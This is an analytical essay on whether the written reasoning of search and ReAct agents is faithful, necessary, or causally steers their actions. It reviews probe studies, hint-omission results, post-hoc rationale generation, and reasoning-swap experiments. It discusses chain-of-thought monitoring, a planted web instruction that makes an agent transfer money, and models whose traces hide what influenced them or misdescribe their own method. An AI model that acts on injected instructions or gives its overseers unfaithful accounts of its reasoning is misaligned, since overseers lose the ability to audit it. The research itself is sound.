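The process stops at the first *k* for which a test *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) equals 1. In web search, for example, *x* is the question, each *s* is what the agent knows so far, each *f* is its next search, and *H* tests whether the agent has found the answer. Earlier results determine both what the agent searches for next and how many searches it makes. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers can perform only a limited number of these steps, but a model that writes down its results can continue beyond that limit.

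Researchers have since tried to measure how much a model could do without text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes this definition more specific by representing the model as a circuit in which each gate turns two 32-bit values into one. An opaque path is a route through the circuit that avoids every point where the model produces ordinary text. The depth is at most *D* if some circuit for the model has no opaque path longer than *D*.

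In open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They warn that it could jump in new designs that carry internal states from one word to the next without turning them into text. Their measure does not change when reinforcement learning makes the written reasoning harder to understand, so even if a low depth forces long reasoning to pass through the text, a person may not be able to follow it.

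Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand the text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. But they claim only that some of the reasoning must appear on a hard task. Other relevant reasoning may stay hidden, like the friend's remark in the Lost Gravity example.

### When the model can do without the text

The necessity argument is weakest when the model's internal state already contains the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this case in two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict its final answer partway through its reasoning. They also asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

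On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before it was apparent in the text, which still read as if the question were open. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions and the text progressed more closely together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the two rates of progress, where 0 means that they kept pace. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the text still did not keep pace on the harder questions.

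Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Passages expressing a change of course or a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal answer shifted substantially, but the results were inconsistent on whether the passage and the shift happened at the same time.

Even on hard questions, some of the reasoning text may be unnecessary. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on harder benchmarks, about 32–67% of the reasoning text came after the model's predicted answer had changed for the last time. Some of this text may be useful checking, but it can't be what first led the model to the answer. A search agent that has already learned where Mack Rides is based could likewise settle on "Germany" before its first search, then produce a trace that looks as if the search had found the answer.

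Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it out. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. None of the models did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

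Gemini got those scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question, and 46% and 18% without them. The added numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more places to compute in parallel. This result shows that extra text can improve an answer without describing how the model reached it, but it doesn't refute the necessity argument, which concerns steps that must happen one after another.

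The limit has since risen. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that, without written reasoning, Astra answered every question correctly in a test with chains of up to ten lookups, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The post also estimates that Astra, again without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15–40 minutes, up from about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because it depends on adding ten imaginary long benchmarks on which Astra is assumed to score zero. Astra also remained poor at some puzzles, scoring 31% on sudoku and 24% on crosswords.

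This improvement did not require a comparable increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth limits how much a model can compute without writing out steps, but models may have been using only a small part of that capacity. So what GPT-4 could not do doesn't reliably show which steps a newer model has to write out.

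Search makes silent reasoning easier still, because it puts the facts into the context. The models Balesni and colleagues tested could combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning when both were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. A search agent still needs a query to find the second page, so the necessity argument gives more reason to trust the query as part of the process than to trust the thought written beside it.

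### Incomplete but still worth reading

A trace can be useful even if it leaves things out. Korbak and colleagues call traces "incomplete representations" of a model's reasoning but recommend monitoring them for signs of misbehaviour. They point out that models often write down their reasons even when they don't have to. In one of their examples, an agent wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A search agent reads pages by strangers, any of which could contain such an instruction. The log would show the page and the transfer, but the agent's stated reason makes the connection much easier to spot.

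This argument is stronger for some search agents than for others. Korbak and colleagues distrust reasoning that comes from prompting an ordinary model, as in ReAct, Self-Ask and IRCoT, because the model's training rewards text that looks helpful and harmless. Search-R1's reward doesn't directly push the reasoning to look that way, but they warn that more training that rewards only correct answers could make thoughts less readable. Rewarding the thoughts themselves, as Zhou and colleagues did for search agents, might make them more sensible but less faithful.

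Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some evidence that imperfect traces are informative. It cites Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young gave 12 open-weight models questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. The reasoning contained words related to the hint in 87.8% of these cases, while the answer shown to the user contained them in 32.8%. In 11.8% of cases, neither did.

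Reading the reasoning clearly reveals more than reading only the answer. But the 87.8% probably overstates how often the models acknowledged the hint's influence, because Young searched for words such as "professor", "pattern" and "source", which can appear in reasoning that doesn't acknowledge it. For hints that appealed to a professor's authority, the words appeared in the reasoning about 97% of the time. In a companion study, a language model that judged the full reasoning rated only 53.9% of responses to such hints as faithful.

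Other defenders question how much the omissions matter. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can push a model toward a particular choice but would not be enough for complex scheming. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that leaving out an influence makes a trace unfaithful. A small undisclosed influence may be tolerable to someone looking for a dangerous plan, but it may be exactly what someone checking why an agent answered "Germany" needs to know about.

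The same difference in purpose affects how researchers measure the quality of a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A trace could score well on both and still be unfaithful.

In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues still called chain of thought "a valuable tool for overseeing AI models", though they qualified this with "currently". Nwadike and colleagues defend its use in evaluation partly because outside researchers often have no access to a model's internal states. This lack of access is a good reason to study the text, but it doesn't make the text more accurate. Nwadike and colleagues accept this, and treat faithfulness as something for researchers to measure and improve. They propose changing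 a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. They argue that anyone who presents a trace as evidence of a model's reasoning should first test its faithfulness and report the result.

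## The case for treating the trace as a plan and not as evidence

Someone who treats a thought as a plan judges it by the search it leads to. Once the search returns a passage, that passage can support the answer without the thought. IRCoT's design comes close to this view, because it uses the model's reasoning to find documents and then discards the reasoning.

### IRCoT's discarded chain

In IRCoT, a separate reader answers the question without seeing the chain of thought that guided the search. Taking the answer from that chain instead usually lowered the score. With the largest Flan-T5 model, F1 fell from 66.5 to 60.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 30.8 to 24.9 on MuSiQue. The separate reader didn't always help GPT-3, but it never did much worse than the chain.

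Timing may be part of the reason. The model writes each sentence before the search that the sentence triggers. If that search finds a paragraph that contradicts the sentence, the program doesn't go back and correct it. A fresh reader sees all the paragraphs at once.

The IRCoT paper also compared the answer F1 of readers that wrote a new chain of thought with that of readers that wrote only an answer. Both kinds used paragraphs that IRCoT had retrieved.

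| Model | What the reader writes | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Answer only | 60.6 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3 | Chain, then answer | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| Flan-T5, largest | Answer only | 59.1 | 66.5 | 30.8 | 42.5 |
| Flan-T5, largest | Chain, then answer | 52.0 | 55.1 | 24.9 | 36.5 |

When given the paragraphs, GPT-3 gained almost nothing on HotpotQA or MuSiQue from reasoning before it answered, and Flan-T5 did clearly worse when it reasoned first.

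This shows that a thought can be useful for finding documents even if nobody relies on it afterwards, but not that the discarded sentences were false or unfaithful.

A thought can be useful even when it is wrong. *TRAD* (2024) describes a web agent that uses its thought to look up similar steps in recorded runs, then follows those examples when choosing an action. In one case the thought was wrong, but the examples it found led the agent to type "New York" into the right box. A rival agent that looked up examples by the task description failed at the same step. This is a single case selected for the paper, so it shows only that a wrong thought can help.

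### What training leaves unchecked

Search-R1's reward depends only on the final answer, so training never tests whether a thought is true. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured one consequence by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the reasoning of several trained search agents, along with the text the agents had retrieved, and asking whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in that text. Neither did in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1, 13.4% for IKEA and 11.1% for AutoRefine.

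Huang and colleagues blame the reward, which is the same whether a correct answer comes from a retrieved page or from memory. The reward is also the same whether a wrong answer comes from a false memory or a misread passage.

These rates need careful reading because they are another model's judgements and seem to come from agents with only 3 billion parameters. Most of the reasoning also passed. The judge was told to ignore whether the answer was correct, so some of the 16% were probably right answers from memory. Even so, a reader who saw a search followed by a confident thought would often have assumed that the thought was based on the search.

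Huang and colleagues try to fix this by having the model label its source. The program gives the model each query a second time, with the rest of the run hidden, and puts the resulting answer from memory beside the retrieved passages. The model then labels which of the two it relied on, and gets extra reward if its final answer matches that source. The share of ungrounded reasoning fell to about 4%. But because the check compares text, the model can pass with either label if memory and passage both contain "Germany", so the label doesn't prove which source it used.

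### Reasons written after the action

Some models learn to write thoughts from examples in which the action came first. The practice goes back at least to *AgentTuning* (2023), in which GPT-4 added thoughts to the agent training runs that had actions but no thoughts, so that they would fit the ReAct format.

Later projects did this more systematically. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes thoughts to accompany recorded human clicks and keystrokes. It sees the task, the earlier steps, the screenshot and the action itself, but has no record of what the person was thinking. In *Embodied-Reasoner* (2025), GPT-4o receives the upcoming action and writes reasoning that leads to it, choosing from five styles. Two of these are "Self-Reflection" and "Double Verification", so a model trained on these examples can learn to sound as if it is checking its work,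 even though the next action had already been chosen when the reasoning was written.

Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, applied the idea to a search agent. A strong reasoning model first solves difficult questions by searching the web. Li and colleagues keep its actions and observations but throw away its thoughts, which they found long-winded and likely to overfill the context. A second model then writes a replacement thought *τ*ₜ for each step:

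*τ*ₜ ~ *π*\*(*τ* | *H*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here *π*\* is the second model, *H*ₜ₋₁ is the run so far, *a*ₜ is the action and *o*ₜ is its result. In the finished example, the thought comes before the search, but the model that wrote the thought already had the search result.

The clearest case is Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, because there the original cause of many actions is known. They wanted to train agents that search more thoroughly, and produced the examples as follows:

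1. A program draws a random plan of three to eight tool calls. The first is always a web search. Each of the others is a search or the opening of a page, with equal probability, whatever the question is.
2. A model called Qwen3-32B attempts the question with this plan in its prompt. The program also begins each thought with a scripted cue. Before a page opening, for example, the cue says that several links look promising and that it may be worth inspecting one.
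3. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the program keeps those with a correct answer in the correct format.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces every thought. It receives the question, the steps it has already rewritten, the latest observation and the current action. Its instructions are that the new thought "must logically justify the current Action".
5. A smaller model trains on the rewritten runs, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for the answer and the format.

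In their main text, Zeng and colleagues call the fourth step paraphrasing. But in the procedure in their appendix, Claude doesn't see the thought it is replacing, so it has to invent a reason that fits the action.

The random plan strongly affected what the model did. Qwen opened 0.05 pages per question with an ordinary ReAct prompt and 1.64 with the plan and the cues, and it followed the plan about 77% of the time. A rewritten thought might include a sensible reason to open a page, such as that the Mack Rides page should name the company's country, but in most cases the model would not have opened a page without the plan.

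Leaving out the rewriting made little difference to the trained agent. Its average score on multi-hop questions fell from 0.650 to 0.648, and the largest drop on any of the four measures was 0.013. Leaving out the cues lowered the multi-hop score to 0.609 and the score on WebWalkerQA, a browsing test, from 0.474 to 0.411, although the score on graduate-level science questions rose. Zeng and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on whether the reasoning leads to the right use of tools, which is what we would expect if the trace is a working plan.

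Still, the rewriting doesn't prove that the trained model's own thoughts are unfaithful. When that model answers a new question, it has no random plan, and it writes the thought before the action. It may have learned to act on what it writes, so its thoughts may cause its actions even though the thoughts in the training data were written after the actions. But the rewriting does remove a reason to expect faithful thoughts, because the model learned to write reasons from text that didn't report anyone's reasons.

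### The "not explainability" argument

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026; earlier version 2025) make a more general argument about all reasoning text. They conclude that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without some further check, which is a weaker claim than the title. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

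They begin with four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- *Causal relevance*: the steps make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer really comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other factor.
- *Completeness*: the chain discloses every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
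- *Soundness*: the reasoning is correct by the standards of logic or of the field.

Barez and colleagues call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model may really have reasoned badly. The second statement is right, because a chain that accurately reports a mistake is faithful. The argument works just as well with the other three conditions.

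They next show that chains often break the conditions. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which models followed a planted hint and seldom mentioned it. Models also correct errors silently. In one illustration, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, but then uses 13 in the sum and gets the correct total of 30. Using 16 would have given 33, so the model must have found the right length without writing down how.

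Another example is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one. This is good evidence that a model can be wrong about its own method, but weaker evidence about ReAct thoughts. Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, too late to affect it, whereas a ReAct thought is in the context when the model chooses its action.

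Barez and colleagues then argue that the problem is likely to last. A Transformer does many things in parallel, while a chain of thought describes one sequence of steps. The model may also have several routes to the same answer. For example, it may still give 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on these mechanisms comes mostly from smaller models.

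The point about parallel computation is weaker than it seems, because by their own definition a faithful chain can leave out most of what happens inside the model as long as it gets the important causes right. "The maker is Mack Rides, so search for Mack Rides" could correctly summarize a lot of parallel computation. A more serious problem is that the model can have several routes to an answer. If it already remembers that Lost Gravity came from Germany, its thought about Mack Rides may be true and relevant to the question but unnecessary for reaching the answer.

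Zaman and Srivastava challenge a different step, from the fact that a chain omits a hint to the conclusion that the chain is unfaithful. They took chains that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention it, and gave them to the model with the hint removed. They then measured

effect through the chain = E[*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

where *x* is the question without the hint, *c*ₕ is the chain written with the hint, *c* is the chain written without it, and *p* is the probability of the hinted answer. When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the three smaller models they tested became more likely to give the hinted answer on all three datasets. The result was less uniform elsewhere. For a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, chains written after a hint hidden in the question's metadata made the hinted answer less likely.

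So a chain that omits a hint can still help produce the answer, rather than just justify a decision the model has already made. However, this defends the chain mainly as a plan. If the professor's suggestion shaped the answer through the chain, a reader looking for the source of the answer still wouldn't find the suggestion there. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete and don't consider the omission alone enough to call it unfaithful, but an auditor lacks the same information whichever term is used.

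To see how researchers use chains of thought, Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on the subject by reading excerpts. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a faithful account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, the share was 14 out of 35. These numbers suggest that misplaced trust could do harm, but they don't measure how often chains are unfaithful.

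One objection is that the standard is too strict, since people also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters others can check a person's account against documents, whereas people often use a chain of thought without any such check. A search agent's thoughts are easier to check than most models' because its log contains documents, but the thoughts still need to be checked against them.

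### The difference between a report and evidence

Even if every thought were perfectly faithful and described exactly what produced the answer, readers would know why the model answered as it did but not whether the answer was true.

One question in the IRCoT paper asks which 1935 MGM musical also starred the tap-dancing soloist of *My Feet Keep Dancing*. Without search, GPT-3 wrote that the soloist was Eleanor Powell and answered with a musical she had starred in. According to the sources, the soloist was Fayard Nicholas. A version that searched once answered *Top Hat*. With IRCoT, GPT-3 named Nicholas and gave the reference answer, *An All-Colored Vaudeville Show*.

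The chains about Powell and Nicholas both give the soloist, then the film, then the answer, in the same confident tone. The Powell chain may be faithful, if GPT-3 did pick the film because it had identified Powell as the soloist. Even then, the chain would accurately record the model's mistake but provide no evidence that Powell danced the solo.

Elementary probability makes the same point. Let *C* be the claim that Powell was the soloist, and let *s* be the event that the model writes this. Then

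odds of *C* after *s* = odds of *C* before *s* × P(*s* | *C*) ÷ P(*s* | not *C*)

A sentence in the trace is evidence for a claim only if the model is more likely to write it when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Even a faithful trace can fail this test, because a model that faithfully reports a bad memory may be about as likely to write the sentence in either case. The sentence then barely changes the odds that the claim is true.

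Repeating a claim in the trace adds little evidence that it is true. If the model has named Powell in one sentence, it will probably name her in the next and build its answer on her, whether or not she was the soloist, so the ratio for the second mention is close to 1. A vote among several chains from one model has the same problem, because they can all agree by sharing the same false memory.

A model with a good record on such facts deserves some trust, and its statement is then weak evidence, much like the word of a well-informed person. But that record has to come from comparing earlier statements with outside sources, and an auditor needs to know whether the model can be trusted this time. If the statement repeats a retrieved passage, the auditor can cite that passage, but otherwise the only support is the model's own statement.

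### Fewer false statements, but not because of the thoughts

IRCoT's developers checked how often GPT-3's chains contained false statements. For 40 random questions from each of their four datasets, they read the chains GPT-3 wrote without search, after one search, and with IRCoT. They counted a chain as wrong if any sentence before the final answer was untrue. Chains written without search were wrong most often, and IRCoT's were wrong least often. IRCoT produced 50% fewer wrong chains than a single search on HotpotQA and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA.

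The percentages are rough because the study used only 40 questions per dataset. The reader also appears to have written these chains with its answer, so the study probably doesn't cover the sentences that guided the searches. The direction of the result is easy to believe, because the three versions used the same language model and differed in what they gave it to read. The sentences were true more often when the paragraphs were better, which is a good reason to look at the paragraphs.

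IRCoT's developers note that a model can answer correctly after a false statement, and wrongly after a series of true ones, so counting errors in the chain doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. Some of the examples they wrote by hand for IRCoT's prompt happen to contain a false statement followed by a correct answer. One asks for the 2014 population of the city where Lake Wales Medical Center is located. The chain calls Polk County, Florida, a city and gives its population as 15,140. The answer is correct, but 15,140 is the population of the city of Lake Wales. Polk County has more than 600,000 people. In another example, the chain gives 1919 as the birth year of the director of a 1921 silent film, and still picks the correct film.

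### Thoughts as leads

The best reply to this argument is that a thought can be worth reading even if it proves nothing. GPT-3's chain about Eleanor Powell lets a checker find the error by looking up who danced the solo. If GPT-3 had given only the name of a film, the checker would have to work out which step had gone wrong.

Checking the chain one sentence at a time is most useful when the error is in the middle. One question was when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. After a single search, GPT-3 correctly named Pope John XXIII as the author, then wrote that he had died in Rome and answered 1870. He died in Vatican City, and the reference answer is 1952. A reader who did this check would confirm the author and find the mistake in the next line.

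Barez and colleagues discuss a similar use in medicine, where a model might reach the right diagnosis by matching a case from its training data, then explain it with textbook reasoning. A doctor could still use the explanation to understand and verify the diagnosis. They warn that such explanations could encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors in how the model reaches its diagnoses.

Using the trace as a lead also has limits. A checker who follows the chain will look only at claims the model wrote down, and may reject a correct answer because of a false sentence, as could easily happen with Lake Wales. In a longer run, the model may also base later searches on a claim nobody has checked. When the checker finds a source that names Fayard Nicholas, that source supports the answer just as well as it would if the model had written no thoughts.

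## Does the written thought drive the next step?

If a thought steers an agent, changing the thought should change what the agent does next. An experimenter can test this by stopping a run just after a thought, then changing or removing the thought while keeping everything else the same. In the Lost Gravity run, "The maker is Mack Rides" could become "The maker is Intamin". If the model then searches for Intamin, the thought is steering the search, but if it still searches for Mack Rides, the page it had just read was enough to prompt that search.

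The effect of a thought *τ* on an action *a* is

effect = P(*a* | *c*, *τ*) − P(*a* | *c*, *τ*′)

where *c* is the rest of the context and *τ*′ is whatever replaces the thought.

When a test removes some of a model's reasoning, the result depends on what replaces it. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but filling the gap with neutral text of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the model's usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back toward the original ones, so the content did matter, though less than the cut alone had suggested.

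### Placebo thoughts in ALFWorld

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that the content of ReAct's thoughts hardly matters. They used ALFWorld, a household game in which ReAct had done well. A ReAct prompt for this game contains two solved examples, with thoughts written between the actions. Verma and colleagues rewrote these examples in several ways and then gave the model a new game.

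- *Thoughts first*: all the thoughts come at the start of the example, before any action.
- *Thoughts first, no names*: the same, with general words in place of particular objects and locations.
- *Placebo*: a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task replaces the thoughts.
- *Reversed order*: the parts of each thought appear in the opposite order.
- *Failures*: the examples include two invalid actions, and no longer point out what to do next.
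- *Failures explained*: the same, with thoughts that explain why the actions failed.

The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games with each prompt. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60, to save money. The scores are the percentage of games won.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
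| Thoughts first, no names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failures explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

The placebo raised the scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the thoughts guided the agent, it should have lowered the scores sharply. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's performance.

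The Claude result is evidence against that conclusion. Claude won 34 of 60 games with the standard prompt and 18 with the placebo. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, treating the games as independent. GPT-4's rise from 14 games to 22 would arise about 11% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain was only about three games in 134. So the clearest placebo effect in the table is harmful, and it occurs in the model that did best with the standard prompt. GPT-4 won so few games with that prompt that there was little success for good thoughts to explain.

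However, Claude did almost as well as usual with the *Failures* examples, which gave it no advice about the next step. The placebo phrase itself, rather than the lack of advice, may therefore have lowered its score.

The sceptics have firmer evidence for a different claim, that the examples must closely resemble the new task. When both examples came from a different household task, all four models won less than 7% of games. This suggests the models were copying a procedure. The placebo examples still contained every action of a solved game, so a model could copy the procedure from them and ignore the thoughts.

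The experiment also differs from the test described above because it changes the examples in the prompt rather than the agent's own thoughts. A model that sees placebo examples will probably write empty thoughts of its own, but its whole game then goes differently, and the experiment doesn't compare two thoughts at the same point in a game. Verma and colleagues looked only briefly at the thoughts the models wrote. The next action was invalid after 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts and 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. They interpret this as the models failing to act on their thoughts. But an action could also be invalid because the model did follow its thought, for example if the thought said to pick up a bottle that was in another room.

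The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds WebShop, a simulated shop, and keeps the general claim that thoughts have minimal influence. This conflicts with ReAct's original result, in which the agent won far fewer ALFWorld games without thoughts. The two groups used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Neither version tests document search. Household tasks of one type follow much the same routine, so an example in the prompt can supply most of the plan. A document search can depend on a specific name, such as "Mack Rides", that no example can supply.

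### Transplanted and injected reasoning

In 2026, researchers began to change agents' reasoning directly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, in a 9 × 9 grid world. The agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid but not its earlier moves, writes its reasoning, and then moves left, right, up or down.

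In the first experiment, Okcu and colleagues took 396 pairs of decisions, A and B, that had led to different moves. They gave the model the grid from A with the beginning of the reasoning from B, and made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave B's move a probability of 0.60–0.67 and A's move 0.13–0.17. The choice mostly followed B's reasoning, even though the correct grid was in the prompt.

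In the second experiment, Okcu and colleagues inserted a single sentence at 240 points partway through the model's own reasoning to say that the model's second choice was the correct move. They report the results for the 201 cases in which the model had eventually made a different move.

| Model's probability for its eventual move | Inserted sentence changed the preferred move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
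| 0.70–0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85–0.95 | 90.0 |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5 |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so disrupting the format can't explain the result. Editing the text also worked far better than editing the model's internal state. When Okcu and colleagues pushed that state toward a chosen move, they got that move 3.6% of the time, the same as with a random push.

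In these experiments, the model nearly always followed the inserted text, but the setup made this more likely. The inserted sentence named the move, and the model had to choose immediately afterwards, with no chance to reason further and reject it. In an ordinary run, it would usually write more before acting.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Agentic Critical Training*, using 400 ALFWorld choices. Each choice paired an action from an expert's run with a worse one that a model had suggested. They tested Qwen3-8B before and after training that rewarded it for picking the expert's action, regardless of its reasoning. In one condition, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, as though the model had just written it, and asked only for the choice.

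| | Original model (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, writing its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct, with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct, after the wrong argument | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Chose the action the wrong argument favoured | 81.75 | 28.25 |

In the remaining cases after the wrong argument (16% before training and 21% after), the model gave neither action.

The original model followed a planted argument four times in five, but its accuracy was slightly higher when it did no reasoning of its own. So evidence that a thought *can* steer an agent doesn't show that the agent's ordinary thoughts improve its decisions. The reasoning may still have changed individual choices, some for the better and others for the worse, in ways the averages don't show.

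After training, the model was much harder to mislead, but removing its own reasoning now lowered its score by almost six points. It apparently learned to judge the actions better both with and without written reasoning, and to give less weight to an argument that didn't fit the situation. How much a thought steers an agent therefore depends partly on training, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

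### Swapping reasoning between two histories

A planted argument is text the model would not have written. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, avoided this problem by taking reasoning the same model had written for two nearly identical situations and swapping it between them.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as agents managing a small file system. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. Occasionally, a background job switches one file from locked to unlocked or the reverse. The agent learns which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history.

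They first saved 400 decision points per model and varied only the text before the command. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from a different run | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| A correct list of every lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
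| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots did not help, so the benefit did not come just from having more text in which to compute. More surprisingly, the correct list helped less than the model's own reasoning, and the models often moved files that were listed as locked. The reasoning must have contributed something beyond the facts, probably the step from "this file is locked" to "so leave it alone".

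Mouseli and Moayedi next made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the model write its reasoning for each, and then swapped the reasoning between them. They used 114 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 104 for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning written for the locked version, neither model ever moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

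The swap worked only with the whole passage of reasoning. Editing just the statements about the lock changed the decision in a single pair. The models seem to have followed the conclusion about what to do, even when it no longer matched the facts stated above it. An experimenter who changed only "The maker is Mack Rides" in a long thought, and left "so I should look up Mack Rides", might wrongly conclude that the thought had no effect.

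The one exception is Qwen3.5-9B on a harder set of pairs, in which the lock had changed since the agent last saw its value. The model moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 7 with the right reasoning. It rarely moved the file in either case, perhaps because its reasoning seldom reached a firm conclusion. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning in the harder set, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had the right reasoning.

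### Project Ariadne

All these tests made the model act right after the changed text. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, let it continue reasoning, and got nearly the opposite result. A GPT-4o agent answered questions on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first reasoning step and had the agent write all the later steps again. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated how similar the new answer *a*\* was to the original answer *a*, and the score was

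*φ* = 1 − *S*(*a*, *a*\*)

where *S* is the similarity, from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that reversing the step made almost no difference.

| Subject | Average *φ* | Answer nearly unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92 |
| Science | 0.030 | 96 |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20 |

In one example, the first step was a denial that humans cause global warming, but the final answer was still almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the answer comes from the model's memory and the trace has little effect on it.

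The size of the study is unclear. The set-up describes 500 questions, but the overall figure of 76.7% unchanged answers comes from 30 traces. The figures by subject cannot come from those 30 alone, since a rate of 92% needs at least 12 traces and a rate of 96% needs at least 23, for a total of 35.

Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual view. If so, the agent used the rest of its reasoning to correct the false step, as we would want when a thought contradicts something it knows well. The result shows that one bad step need not determine the answer, but not that the whole trace has no effect.

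*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that altered one reasoning step at a time and left the others in place. In the vast majority of cases the change had no meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from the remaining steps. So the chain as a whole can affect the answer even if no single step does.

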